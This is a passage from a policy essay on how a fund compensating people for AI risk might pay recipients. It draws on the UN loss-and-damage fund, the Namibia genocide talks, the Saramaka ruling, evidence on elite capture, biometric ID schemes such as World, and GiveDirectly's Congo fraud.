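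By February 2026, countries had pledged $817 million, signed agreements for about $591 million of it and paid in $445 million. In October the pledges totaled $822 million, according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). This total is less than 0.2% of the lower estimate of losses in 2030.

Hong reports that demand was much higher, with 176 requests worth $2.8 billion in total by the end of June. The first four to complete the review came from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, but in July the board postponed considering them and asked for a more varied package. It added $100 million to the round, including fees, but requests still came to eight times the money available. Belize's board member objected to making countries compete for a place in the queue.

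The board moved its next meeting from October to 15–18 December 2026, so by early December it had not approved a single project.

The fund made one exception to its timetable, after an avalanche of ice and rock on 26 August sent a flood down the Bhote Koshi river in Nepal, killing more than 1,400 people and leaving over 5,000 missing. Nepal asked for $20 million, the most a country can request in one application. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compared the request with the cost of the damage. Board members from the least developed countries, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region demanded an emergency meeting, which took place eight weeks after the flood.

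The board provisionally set aside the $20 million, plus a $1.6 million oversight fee. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a statement from campaigners for a larger fund, notes that Nepal still had to submit a full proposal and get it approved. The money had not arrived by 11 November, according to Il Post's *Il fondo per i danni climatici non ha ancora ripagato nessuno* (2026).

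At the climate conference in Antalya that month, several developing countries wanted a standing procedure for rapid payments, so that the next disaster wouldn't require another emergency meeting. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the co-chairs removed explicit mention of this procedure because other countries objected. The adopted text only encourages the board to learn from its response to Nepal.

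### The no-liability clause

Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is devoted to loss and damage. Rich countries, above all the United States, feared that this would expose them to enormous claims, so paragraph 51 of the decision that adopted the agreement says that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

This wording prevents a country from basing a claim on Article 8, but it doesn't say that countries give up claims with another legal basis. Nauru, a Pacific island state, put this reading on record when it joined the agreement. The clause therefore differs from the releases that ended the Bhopal claims, and from the 1965 treaty as Japan reads it.

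When governments set up the fund, they added that its arrangements "are based on cooperation and facilitation and do not involve liability or compensation". Developing countries had argued that polluters should pay and wanted the fund to be able to commit at least $100 billion a year, but the decision set no target and made every contribution voluntary.

In July 2026 the fund's board members disputed whether to "urge" or "encourage" new contributions, although the 2023 decision had already used "urge". The board chose "urge", but developed countries refused to hold a pledging conference that year. In Antalya the least developed countries asked for a call on developed countries to contribute. The final text left out both that call and a milder sentence about the importance of adequate resources.

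### What the International Court of Justice said

In 2023 the UN General Assembly, at Vanuatu's urging, asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail. In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the Court said that both the climate treaties and general international law oblige states to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. It also said that the treaties do not displace the ordinary rules about what a state owes when it breaks an obligation.

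Under those rules, the offending state must stop the breach and make full reparation to the states it has injured, which may mean restoring what they lost, paying compensation, or formally acknowledging the wrong. An injured state has to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage it suffered, which the Court considered difficult but not impossible. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. The opinion isn't binding and doesn't identify any state as an offender, but it makes it much harder to argue that international law doesn't cover climate compensation.

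The General Assembly had asked about the consequences for vulnerable states and for peoples and individuals, including future generations. The Court said much more about states. An injured state can claim reparation for itself. Because the duty to protect the climate is owed to all states, an uninjured state can also demand that the offender stop and repair the harm to the victims. Whether individuals can hold a state responsible depends on the particular obligation, such as one under a human rights treaty. A family in Tuvalu could not bring a case before the Court, which hears disputes only between states.

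With AI risk, the girl's government would still face an obstacle, because nobody has injured her yet. Until somebody does, the Court's reasoning supports demanding that the other state reduce the danger more than it supports demanding $122. The rule on uninjured states is more useful. If a disaster injured people in Azerbaijan and their government stayed silent, Norway could demand reparation for them, as long as it didn't claim the money for itself.

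### Country ownership or community access

Developing-country governments defend, with good reason, what the fund's rules call country ownership, meaning the country chooses and leads its own projects. A ministry can plan the road, the clinic and the new village together, and it will have to maintain them once the grant runs out. A foreign agency that picks its own projects may leave behind a clinic with no nurses.

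The fund's history also helps explain why some developing-country governments are suspicious of community access. Climate Funds Update reports that developed-country board members stressed the needs of vulnerable communities while trying to reserve a large part of the money for small islands and the poorest countries. Many developing-country members saw this as an attempt to limit the fund's size. A government that resists community access may want to control the money, but it may also suspect that donors are using communities as an excuse to give less.

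Sakshi and Jackson argue for direct community access because vulnerability doesn't follow borders. Communities in a country that doesn't qualify may face worse harm than many people in one that does. Vulnerability also depends on exclusion and on how people are governed, so the worst-hit people may be those their own ministry neglects. Climate Action Network objected in *Expectations for the first Loss Damage Fund Board Meeting* (2024) that the fund's founding rules don't mention human rights or Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent, which would let them refuse a project before it begins.

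Hundreds of civil society groups asked the board in 2024 for a separate source of money that communities could apply to directly. The founding rules promise small grants for communities and Indigenous peoples, but the documents for the first round don't mention community access. A Pacific news report, PINA's *Loss and damage fund proposes helping governments first, local communities later* (2025), gives the order of priority in its title. The decision from the 2025 climate conference, in UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and guidance to the Fund* (2026), lists a small-grants policy among the board's future tasks.

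The two sides are less opposed than they sound. The Guna community on Gardí Sugdub, a crowded island off Panama, decided to move to the mainland as the sea rose, and provided the land. It still needed the government to build the houses, and most families could move only in 2024, after years of delay. Having its own money might have helped the community continue without the government, but a small grant could hardly have paid for three hundred houses.

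Civil society groups suggested some compromises in 2025. The fund could require every programme of budget support to include community grants, send money through national channels that already reach villages, or copy the small-grants programme that the UN Development Programme runs for another environmental fund. The first option seems the most promising because the government would remain the applicant and keep its plan, but would have to pass some of the money to communities. Communities would then need protection against their own leaders taking control of the grants.

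### How much climate finance reaches local level

Campaigners often say that less than 10% of climate finance reaches the local level. The figure comes from *Delivering Real Change* (2017), by Marek Soanes and colleagues at the International Institute for Environment and Development. They examined commitments by international, regional and national climate funds to developing countries between 2003 and 2016, and found about $1.5 billion for locally focused projects. A project could count as local even if a UN agency held the money throughout, so the figure is a poor measure of how much money villagers controlled.

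*Falling Short* (2021), by Rainforest Foundation Norway, found that donors gave about $270 million a year between 2011 and 2020 to support the land rights and forest management of Indigenous peoples and local communities. This was less than 1% of the donors' climate aid. Only 17% of the money went to projects whose descriptions named an Indigenous or community organisation, and even then the organisation may have been a junior partner.

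In reports by the Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund, "direct access" means that a national or regional body receives the money without an international agency in between. That body can be a ministry in the capital rather than a local organisation. Direct access bodies make up a majority of the fund's partners, but Climate Funds Update reports that they handle only about a fifth of its resources.

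None of these figures measures how much money villagers receive or control, and the true share is probably lower than 10%. A low share may be acceptable when the money protects villagers in other ways, since a national flood-warning system can save their lives without giving them any money. But it would be a serious failure in a scheme that claimed to be paying villagers what it owed them.

### What a state-based fund gains and loses

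Building the fund around states made agreement possible. Nearly 200 governments adopted its rules on the first day of the Dubai conference, and they would hardly have agreed if the fund had proposed to pay their citizens without going through them. Governments can also act together. A few blocs of board members forced the emergency meeting on Nepal, which thousands of separate flood victims could not have done.

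The drawback is that people whose ministry is hostile or uninterested have no way to apply. The shortage of money and the argument with the World Bank, however, explain much of the fund's slowness. A fund that paid individuals could have both problems, so it would be unfair to blame the delays on the choice of recipients. SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026) identifies the shortage of money in its title.

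An AI fund would have less need for ministries to choose projects. The climate fund needs proposals because losses differ and it can afford to cover only a few of them. If an AI fund paid each person an equal share, a country's total would depend only on its population, and its government would not have to write a proposal.

### Solidarity or compensation

In Fill The Fund's statement on Nepal, Tasneem Essop of Climate Action Network says that developed countries "cannot treat their obligations as a matter of goodwill". Whether payment is an obligation or a matter of goodwill affects who should be paid as well as how much.

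If the money is given in solidarity, the giver can reasonably send it where the need is greatest, attach conditions and ask for a plan. People who are well off get nothing, and the giver wrongs nobody by choosing a different village. Compensation, by contrast, goes to whoever holds the claim, rich or poor, just as a driver who injures a cyclist can't insist on seeing her household budget before paying.

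But calling climate payments compensation would not by itself get them to villagers. The Court treats the injured state as the main claimant, so the money would go to that state's treasury, probably with fewer conditions than the fund imposes now. Power would shift from donors to recipient governments, and a neglected village might be no better off.

The change would be greater for AI risk, because the main claim belongs to each person. A fund that paid compensation would have to account for every share, even when a treasury handled the money. It would also owe something to Norwegians and Californians, whom a solidarity fund would leave out. The girl would get less as a result. If the same $1 trillion went only to the poorer half of the world, she would get about $244 instead of $122. Many people would prefer that division, and it may well do more good, but it would leave the claims of the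 richer half unpaid.

AI developers will probably resist the word "compensation", as rich countries did in Paris. Giving up the word may be tolerable if claims for actual harm remain open, as they did under the Paris clause. Developing countries lost more by also accepting voluntary contributions. An agreement on AI could disclaim fault and still impose a compulsory levy, with a fixed share for each person.

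## Paying communities and peoples

A fund that distrusts ministries but can't find every person could pay existing villages, tribes and peoples. The girl's village would receive $61,000 for its 500 residents in a single transfer, and could buy something that none of them could afford with $122. First, though, somebody has to decide who belongs to the village and who speaks for it, and the village has to agree to the terms. Then someone has to keep the money safe and choose how to spend it, without mistreating residents who disagree or neighbours who don't count as members.

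### Who belongs

The Saramaka of Suriname are an easy case. They number about 30,000 and descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest. Between 1997 and 2004 the government issued logging and mining concessions on their land, and companies took valuable timber without consulting or paying them. In Saramaka People v. Suriname (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered the state to recognise their ownership of the land and put $675,000 into a development fund for them.

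The Court normally requires a list of named victims. It did not require one here, partly because every Saramaka belongs to one of twelve clans, inherited through the mother, so the Saramaka can tell who is a member. Suriname objected that some Saramaka had moved to the capital and no longer lived by the old customs. The Court answered that these people were still Saramaka, and that it was up to the Saramaka to settle, by their own rules, any doubts about what they could claim on the group's behalf.

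Membership rules are harder to sustain when they decide who gets cash. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, shares casino profits among its members. To enrol, a person must descend from somebody on a 1924 list and have at least one-sixteenth Eastern Cherokee ancestry. If a member with exactly one-sixteenth has children with someone who has no Eastern Cherokee ancestry, those children cannot enrol and receive nothing, even if their cousins in the same town are paid.

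The Pechanga Band in California removed two extended families, about 200 adults, in the mid-2000s, saying their ancestry didn't qualify them for membership. Each member was then receiving well over $100,000 a year from the band's casino. The band denied that money was a factor, but each removal increased the remaining members' shares.

An AI fund that paid $122 per member would create the opposite temptation. A village that listed 600 residents instead of 500 would gain $12,200. The fund could guard against this by collecting residents' names and comparing each village's list with all the others, but it would then have most of what it needs to pay people directly.

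### Who speaks for the group

Germany ruled what is now Namibia from 1884 to 1915. Between 1904 and 1908 its troops killed an estimated 65,000 Herero, about four-fifths of their population, and 10,000 Nama, about half of theirs. The troops shot people, drove them into the desert, or worked and starved them in camps. In 2006 Namibia's parliament unanimously backed a motion by the Herero paramount chief that asked Germany to acknowledge genocide, apologise and make reparations. Seven independent UN experts who wrote to both governments say the motion also called for three-way talks that included the affected communities (UN Special Rapporteurs, 2023). The talks that began in 2015 were confidential and included only the German and Namibian governments.

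German and Namibian envoys initialled a joint declaration in May 2021. In the main terms, reproduced in Talmon's *Reconciliation Without Reparation* (2023), Germany acknowledged events that "from today's perspective, would be called genocide" and promised €1.1 billion over 30 years. According to the development magazine D+C, €1,050 million of this is for development projects to benefit the victims' descendants and €50 million is for reconciliation, remembrance and research, with the two governments running both programmes. The declaration does not use the word "reparations", but it provides that these amounts "settle all financial aspects" of the matter. Talmon points out that Germany had spent roughly the same sum on ordinary development aid to Namibia in the thirty years since its independence.

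The Ovaherero Traditional Authority and the Nama Traditional Leaders Association took no part in the negotiations. According to information the rapporteurs received, they represent most Herero and most Nama. The governments were willing to let descendants act only as technical advisers with no power to decide, but the two bodies insisted on a seat of their own. Other leaders did join. Five descendants sat in the Namibian delegation, and a coalition of 24 traditional authorities and royal families advised its head, who was himself Herero. The German broadcaster DW notes that it is unclear how many people these leaders represented.

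Germany argues in its defence that only the elected Namibian government represents all Namibians in international law. Talmon agrees, and argues that Germany would have broken international law by negotiating with the communities against that government's will. He adds that the UN declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights isn't binding and gives nobody a right to join talks between states. The rapporteurs disagree, holding that the two peoples have a legal status separate from the state's, so no valid negotiation can take place without them. Human Rights Watch (2023) accused both governments of dodging their obligations.

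Talmon may well be right about who can sign an agreement between two states, but that doesn't make the Namibian government a good representative for this claim. The Herero and Nama are minorities, so a government can win elections without them, and most voters descend from people the extermination orders did not target.

By early December 2026 the two governments had still not concluded an agreement. In March the German Federal Foreign Office had described the negotiations as ongoing (*Germany and Namibia*, 2026). In August the Ovaherero authority was still vowing to fight the declaration (Endjala, *Ovaherero authority vows to fight genocide declaration ‘to the end’*, 2026). It had gone to Namibia's High Court in January 2023 with an opposition party and the Nama authorities. They have since tried to bring Amnesty International into the case (Nangolo, *Swartbooi, chiefs invite Amnesty International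 into genocide court battle*, 2026). In October a Herero leader and a Nama leader watched from the visitors' gallery in Berlin as the German parliament debated the genocide (DW, *A century after Namibia genocide, Germany is still struggling*, 2026). Parliament sent two opposition motions to a committee (Nangolo, *German parliament revisits genocide deal*, 2026).

The terms have improved, though. On 30 November Namibia's vice president, Lucia Witbooi, told traditional leaders that the draft was in its final legal review before going to parliament. Windhoek Observer's *Namibia to invite German president to apologise for genocide in parliament* lists what the government says it has won since 2021. Germany would pay over 23 years instead of 30, which raises the average from about €37 million a year to €48 million. The parties could review the funding later, and the agreement would include descendants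 living abroad. The money would go to a separate body outside the ministries' budgets, and the affected communities would have a decisive voice in its projects and land purchases. So the resistance has probably changed who would receive and spend the money, even though the two governments are still the only negotiators.

It is less clear whom Germany should have talked to instead. In June the Okandjoze Chiefs' Assembly, a different group of traditional leaders, demanded N$17 trillion (roughly $1 trillion), according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026). In late November it petitioned parliament to suspend any vote and hold public hearings. *Nama forum seeks N$1.04 trillion in restitution* (Kakelo, 2026) reports that in October the Nama Indigenous Peoples Forum asked the High Court to recognise ancestral land rights and order negotiations over N$1.04 trillion, about a sixteenth of the Assembly's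 demand. Elections decide which of a country's rival parties will govern, but no comparable process decides among these bodies.

Suriname tried to use the same difficulty against the Saramaka, arguing that only their paramount chief, not the captains of the twelve clans, could represent them. The Court replied that this argument was a natural result of Suriname's own failure to recognise the Saramaka in law, since a recognised body would have chosen its representatives by its own traditions. An AI fund could ask groups to register a representative before there is any money to fight over.

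### Asking a village to accept a risk

The Saramaka judgment is also one of the clearest legal statements of what a community's consent involves. A government that wants to mine or log must consult the Saramaka early, tell them about the dangers to health and the environment, and respect their own way of reaching decisions. For a large project with a major impact, the Saramaka must also agree. The Court also gave them a right to a reasonable share of the benefits, which it treated as a form of compensation. That is close to what Bostrom and colleagues want for the girl.

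Money may make consent harder to get. In 1993, one candidate site for burying Switzerland's nuclear waste was a mountain beside Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,000 people. For *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents shortly before a referendum. When asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8% said yes. When the same people were asked to suppose that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500, support dropped to 24.6%.

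The size of the offer made no difference. The interviewers raised it to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind. In a second survey, of 206 people in other communities that were being considered, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

This is the closest evidence there is on paying a community for a risk before any harm occurs. The repository had injured nobody and might never have. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think that many villagers had been willing to accept it as a duty to their country, and that the offer of money turned this duty into a transaction they did not want to make. Economists call this effect *crowding out*, because the payment displaces an existing motive.

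The villagers may also have read the offer as a warning, reasoning that nobody would pay $6,500 a year for something harmless. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 6% of respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the size of the risk. But people may infer risk from an offer without being able to report it. Economists have since shown formally how an offer of payment can convey bad news about the task.

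The method also has weaknesses. The same people answered both questions, one after the other, so some may have wanted to show the interviewer that they couldn't be bought, and their answers had no consequences. When the village held a real vote in 1994, with yearly payments to the municipality on offer, it approved the repository. The voters of the surrounding canton blocked it in 1995, which leaves open whether the affected community was the village or the whole canton.

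A more recent German experiment avoids the problem of asking the same person twice by randomly assigning about 10,000 people to different versions of an imaginary referendum on a power line near their homes. Offering money to the community had no effect on support, while offering it to residents personally reduced support. Either crowding out or bad news could explain this result. Broader research on crowding out is mixed, and some studies of blood donation, for example, find that rewards increase donations.

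So a developer shouldn't expect to buy a village's approval of AI risk, and offering money to individuals might even turn people against the technology. That is a problem for the developer but hardly an objection to compensation. If people become more hostile to AI because a payment made them think about the danger, they are better informed than before. The Swiss villagers also didn't say they would refuse money for a repository that was going ahead regardless, which is closer to the girl's situation. Still, a fund would be wise to keep any vote on the technology separate from the payments.

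### Keeping and spending the money

The Court had a committee of three decide how to carry out the Saramaka fund's projects. The Saramaka chose one member, the state chose another, and they chose the third together. The committee had to consult the Saramaka before each decision. This arrangement is a sensible check on a single powerful chief, but it gave the government that had wronged the Saramaka a say in their compensation. An AI fund would do the equivalent if it gave the developer a seat on every village committee.

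Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* reports that Suriname paid the full $675,000 into the fund, and that the money helped to finance a drinking-water project, an outpatients' clinic, a community centre, equipment for a boarding school and a bilingual method of teaching mathematics. An equal division would have given each Saramaka about $22.50, so the clinic was almost certainly the better use. But the fund was for projects in the traditional territory, so Saramaka in the capital presumably got little from it.

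Paying the money was easier than complying with the rest of the judgment. ESCR-Net reports that the state had not granted title to the land by 2011, when the Court checked, and that it continued to issue new concessions there. A government or company may prefer to pay a modest sum and carry on as before. AI developers could likewise come to treat payments to communities as a substitute for making their systems safer.

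Elite capture is the usual worry about paying communities, and there is good evidence on it from Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with grants they managed themselves. Engineers later dug samples out of the roads to estimate how much rock and sand the villages had used, and Olken compared the estimated cost with the official accounts. About 28% of the spending was missing in villages that faced the usual 4% chance of a government audit, compared with about 19% in villages where officials knew in advance that an audit was certain.

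Inviting more villagers to public meetings about the accounts had little effect overall. It reduced theft from wages, which the workers could see, but not from materials. Anonymous comment forms helped when schoolchildren took them home, but not when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The audits also led officials, who could now steal less, to give more of the jobs to their relatives.

If the girl's village lost money at these rates, it would lose about $17,000 of its $61,000 without an audit and $11,600 with one. An audit would be worth paying for if it cost less than about $5,400. Delivering the money to 500 people would cost $10,000 at $20 each, so paying the community isn't obviously cheaper, even with an audit. However, a road offers more chances to inflate the bill than most things a village might buy, and a village that divided the cash in public would probably lose less.

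Village leaders can also take more than their share legally, so elite capture is not quite the same as missing money. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues looked for elite capture in Indonesian welfare programmes in *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019). They found that relatives of formal office-holders were more likely to receive some of the benefits, but calculated that ending this favouritism entirely would have improved the programmes' value to recipients by less than 1%. Most of the programmes' lost value came from failing to identify the poor.

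Some donors hope that community money will also make a village more democratic. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Casey, Glennerster and Miguel tested this in Sierra Leone, where a programme gave randomly chosen villages grants of nearly $5,000 and months of help in involving women and young people. These villages ended up with better facilities and more trade than villages outside the programme, but their women and young people had no more influence over later decisions. A fund can reasonably hope to improve a village's facilities, but it should plan on the village's politics staying as they are.

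### Group awards and personal shares

Members of a group often prefer to decide for themselves. In February 2003 a militia attacked Bogoro, a village in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and killed many villagers. The International Criminal Court (ICC) later convicted Germain Katanga of crimes in the attack. In March 2017 it awarded each of 297 victims a symbolic $250, along with collective help with housing, schooling, earning a living and psychological care (ICC 2017). JURIST's *ICC awards reparations to victims of 2003 Congo attack* (2017) reports that the judges meant the $250 as meaningful relief, not payment for the harm. The judges valued the victims' total harm at about $3.75 million and set Katanga's liability at $1 million. He had no money, so the Court turned to its Trust Fund for Victims, which relies largely on donations from governments.

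The Trust Fund for Victims explains that it followed the victims' wishes and gave most of them a personal budget, which made the collective part much less collective in practice. A person who had lost a home and livestock had $3,450 to allocate, and someone who had lost only personal belongings had $600. Victims could divide their budgets among school fees, building work or equipment for a small business, and change their minds later. Thirty-one victims lived outside the country and received theirs in cash because the fund couldn't run projects for them.

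An evaluation that the fund commissioned from University of Edinburgh researchers found that about 81% of those asked leaned towards saying the process had brought them reparation. That is a good result for so little money. The $250 payments had all gone out by 2018, but the last of the other help didn't arrive until 2023, twenty years after the attack.

Personal budgets suited the victims because they had little in common except the attack. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians also pays its members individually, although it is an established people with its own government. The band owns its casino collectively. About half of the profits it receives go to services such as health care and schools, and members share the rest equally. Yelizarova writes in *The Missing Institution* that the payments are $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year and that tribal law protects them. A trust keeps each child's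 share until adulthood so that parents can't spend it, and young people often have to take a course on managing money before they can collect.

The payments to adults seem to have helped their children. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) used a survey that had begun following Cherokee and other local children before the casino opened. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21. It also made teenagers 22% less likely to commit a minor crime. The group held the asset and paid both itself and its members, so nobody had to choose between them.

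This arrangement could work for AI if a people owned shares in the companies. A village that receives a single payment of $61,000 has no future profits to divide. The trust for children is easier to copy and would suit the girl, whose $122 could otherwise be spent on her uncle's debts.

A group's right to run its own affairs can leave a member with no remedy against it. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. The tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, so it refused to enrol hers, although they had grown up there and spoke the language. She sued under a federal law that guaranteed equal protection. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she couldn't bring the claim against the tribe in federal court.

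Outside courts have good reasons to stay out of a small people's decisions about membership, but there is no similar reason to let those decisions determine whether somebody receives compensation for a danger to her own life. A fund could accept a council's word on who shares in the clinic and still pay $122 directly to anyone the council leaves out.

### Claims for a risk that falls on everyone

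Some harms from AI fall on particular places. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes residents near data centres in Ohio, whose electricity company told them to expect a $27 increase in their bills in 2025, partly because of the centres' demand. Other towns have reported trouble with their water supply. These communities are easy to identify, and who should be paid depends on the damage. Households should get rebates for higher bills, while money for a failing water main should go to the town. But their claim is for ordinary local harm, not for the risk of extinction, which is no higher for people who live beside a data centre.

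The biodiversity treaty's Cali Fund is a precedent for reserving part of a worldwide fund for communities. The treaty's members created it in 2024, and it asks companies that profit from publicly available genetic data, such as drug makers and seed companies, to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half of the money should support the "self-identified needs" of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The money can go through institutions that these groups choose or through their governments, so a country that opposes direct payments can avoid them. Contributions are voluntary, and companies were slow to make any in the fund's first year.

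The half share makes sense for biodiversity, because these communities have looked after many of the plants and animals from which the data comes. It would be hard to justify for AI risk. The United Nations usually puts the number of Indigenous people at 476 million, about 6% of humanity. If half of a $1 trillion fund went to them alone, each would get about $1,050 and every other person about $65, though all face roughly the same chance of being killed. Some peoples may still have an extra claim for a shared good such as their language, but what they could lose varies between peoples, so a fixed percentage for the whole category is a poor way to meet such claims.

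For a few peoples, a group payment is the only kind possible. Perhaps a hundred people live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. They drive off visitors, and India forbids anyone to approach because an ordinary infection could wipe them out. AI endangers them as much as anyone else, but nobody can ask for their consent, find out who speaks for them or pay each of them $122. At most, a fund could decently use their combined share, about $12,000, to help keep boats away.

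Most people belong to several overlapping groups, so a fund that paid only through communities could easily pay for the same person more than once. It could also miss people. A man who has moved from Baku to Istanbul, left his religion and lost touch with his relatives might not count as a member of any group, though he is in as much danger as people who do. The same goes for many outcasts and for people who prefer to be on their own.

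One solution is to give each person a single share and let them assign it. Italy does something like this with 0.8% of its income tax, which taxpayers can direct to the state or to one of several religious bodies. Most don't choose, and the government divides their portion according to the choices of those who do, so the Catholic Church gets much more than its supporters assigned to it.

An AI fund could offer the same choice with a different default. The girl's parents could put some of her share towards the village clinic, but if they did nothing, all of it would stay in her own account. The clinic's backers would then have to persuade the villagers that it was worth their money, and a village with a hated headman would probably not get a clinic.

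## Paying each person directly

Villagers can assign their own shares only if a fund can pay each of them, and nobody has tried to pay everyone in the world. The fund would have to list people, stop them from collecting twice, reach those without accounts, look after children's money, send the payments and handle complaints. How much it can spend on these tasks depends on how much money it has to distribute. If it had $350 billion a year, a figure from a US bill, an equal split among 8.3 billion people would give each person about $42 a year.

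### Listing everyone

A fund that enrolled people automatically would rely on governments' identity databases, birth registers and voter rolls, which have large gaps. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity. The number was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half of those who still lack proof of identity are children whose births nobody registered.

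The estimate combines a survey of adults with UNICEF's birth registration rates, according to the World Bank's notes on the data. It therefore gives a rough count of people without ID but no way to find them. Some 412 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID*. About a fifth of adults there have no ID, and in Niger men are some 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one.

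Requiring official papers would therefore exclude many of the people to whom $42 is worth most. The fund could instead accept weaker evidence from them. If nobody registered the girl's birth, the village nurse or schoolteacher could vouch for her. A dishonest teacher could invent a few pupils, but the fund would lose only $42 on each, and it could check a sample of the names.

The list also goes out of date. About 60 million people die each year, and if their relatives or local officials kept collecting their payments, the first year's deaths alone would cost the fund $2.5 billion a year. Invented people are a familiar problem on government payrolls. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) reports that a fifth of teachers' salaries in Uganda in 1993 went to "ghosts", teachers who did not exist.

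### One share each

Within a country, officials can find most duplicates by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. This works less well across borders. A man with two passports may be listed as Əliyev in Azerbaijan and Aliyev in Turkey, and neither government will show the fund its whole register to help it find such cases.

Biometrics offer a way round this. A camera turns the pattern of a person's iris into a string of digits, and a computer compares it with every string already on file. But checking all 8.3 billion people against each other would take about 34 quintillion comparisons. Even at an assumed error rate of one in a trillion, the system would mistake about 34 million pairs of different people for one person trying to collect twice.

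Such a strict check may not be worth the cost. If 2% of people collected twice, the fund would lose $7 billion a year. Scanning everyone at $5 each would cost about $41.5 billion, so the scans would take about six years to pay for themselves, and that ignores the people they wrongly turned away. But with no checks at all, criminals could register millions of fake people. Cheap checks within each country, with closer ones where the numbers look odd, seem a better use of the money.

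The best-known attempt at a worldwide biometric check is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. Its device, the Orb, scans a person's irises and face, then issues a credential meant to show that the holder is a real person who has not enrolled before. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), or roughly one person in 460 worldwide.

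Regulators in several countries have acted against World. *German watchdog orders Sam Altman's biometric ID project World to delete data* (Davies, 2024) reports that a German regulator found that the project had broken European data protection rules. In Kenya, World offered people tokens worth roughly 8,000 shillings (then about $55) for a scan. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' iris data after High Court ruling* (2026) reports that the High Court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2025, citing missing privacy assessments and concerns about coerced consent, and that World had deleted the Kenyan scans by January 2026.

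The Kenyan tokens were worth more than the girl's yearly share. The same objection would apply more strongly to a fund that paid $42 only to people who gave up their iris scans, because it would be making them trade their data for money it already owed them.

In November 2025, Thailand ordered World to delete 1.2 million iris scans. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) notes that Brazil and the Philippines had already banned the project. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* reports that Thai investigators also found an apparent scheme to hire people to scan their irises for coins that someone else would use. In such a scheme, every scan could belong to a real person enrolling for the first time, and the money would still go to someone else.

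There is also a conflict of interest. OpenAI would presumably pay into the fund, so a business that its chief executive co-founded should not decide who counts as a claimant.

### People without accounts

The World Bank (2025) counts 1.3 billion adults without an account at a bank or mobile-money service. Mobile money lets people hold and send money by phone and exchange it for cash at a local shop. Nearly 900 million of these adults have a phone, including 530 million with a smartphone. For those with a phone, opening an account is probably the easiest part of paying them directly, at least where a mobile-money service exists and local shops have enough cash.

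That leaves some 400 million adults with neither an account nor a phone. The fund could give them SIM cards, but many countries require identification for those too, and 41% of adults without ID said in World Bank surveys that they cannot buy a SIM card. So the same people may be missing from the list, the phone network and the banks. Somebody would have to bring them cash, and would take a commission for it.

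### Children's shares

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, so around $100 billion of each year's $350 billion would belong to children. Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, gives a child's dividend to the parent who applies for it. If no parent applied, the child can claim the missed dividends on turning 18. An AI fund should copy that second rule, because it would help children whose births nobody registered.

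The alternative is a trust like the one the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians uses for its casino payments. If the fund saved $42 a year for the girl from birth and earned 3% above inflation, she would have nearly $1,000 at 18, which could pay for something that a single $42 payment would not.

But a trust has a drawback here that it doesn't have in North Carolina, because the fund is paying the girl for the risk that she may die in a catastrophe. If the catastrophe comes when she is nine, she will have had no benefit from the money. Paying her parents now lets them spend some of it on her while she is alive. A sensible compromise might be to pay half to the parents and save the other half, though two small payments cost more to administer than one.

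### Fraud in a cash programme

GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends unconditional cash to poor families, has as much experience as anyone with paying people directly. It usually sends the money by phone, and a family normally registers its SIM card with an independent mobile-money agent. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the nearest agent could be a long and dangerous journey away, so GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards.

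Some GiveDirectly staff kept the SIM cards registered to families and put different ones in the families' phones. From August 2022, the charity sent payments in the families' names and the thieves collected them. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) describes how the thieves had recruited colleagues in every department that should have caught them, including the audit team and the call centre, and suppressed complaints from families who had received nothing. They chose the most remote villages because people there were unlikely to complain. New auditors found signs of the fraud in January 2023, in a nearby programme that had not yet started paying.

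The thieves took just under $1.2 million, or 0.8% of everything GiveDirectly delivered worldwide that year. That was a small share for the charity as a whole, but 1,900 families lost their first five months of payments. Beasley (2023), in *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*, puts the programme at $7 million over two years, so even the charity's first estimate of the theft, $900,000, was about 13% of the total. GiveDirectly recovered only $11,500.

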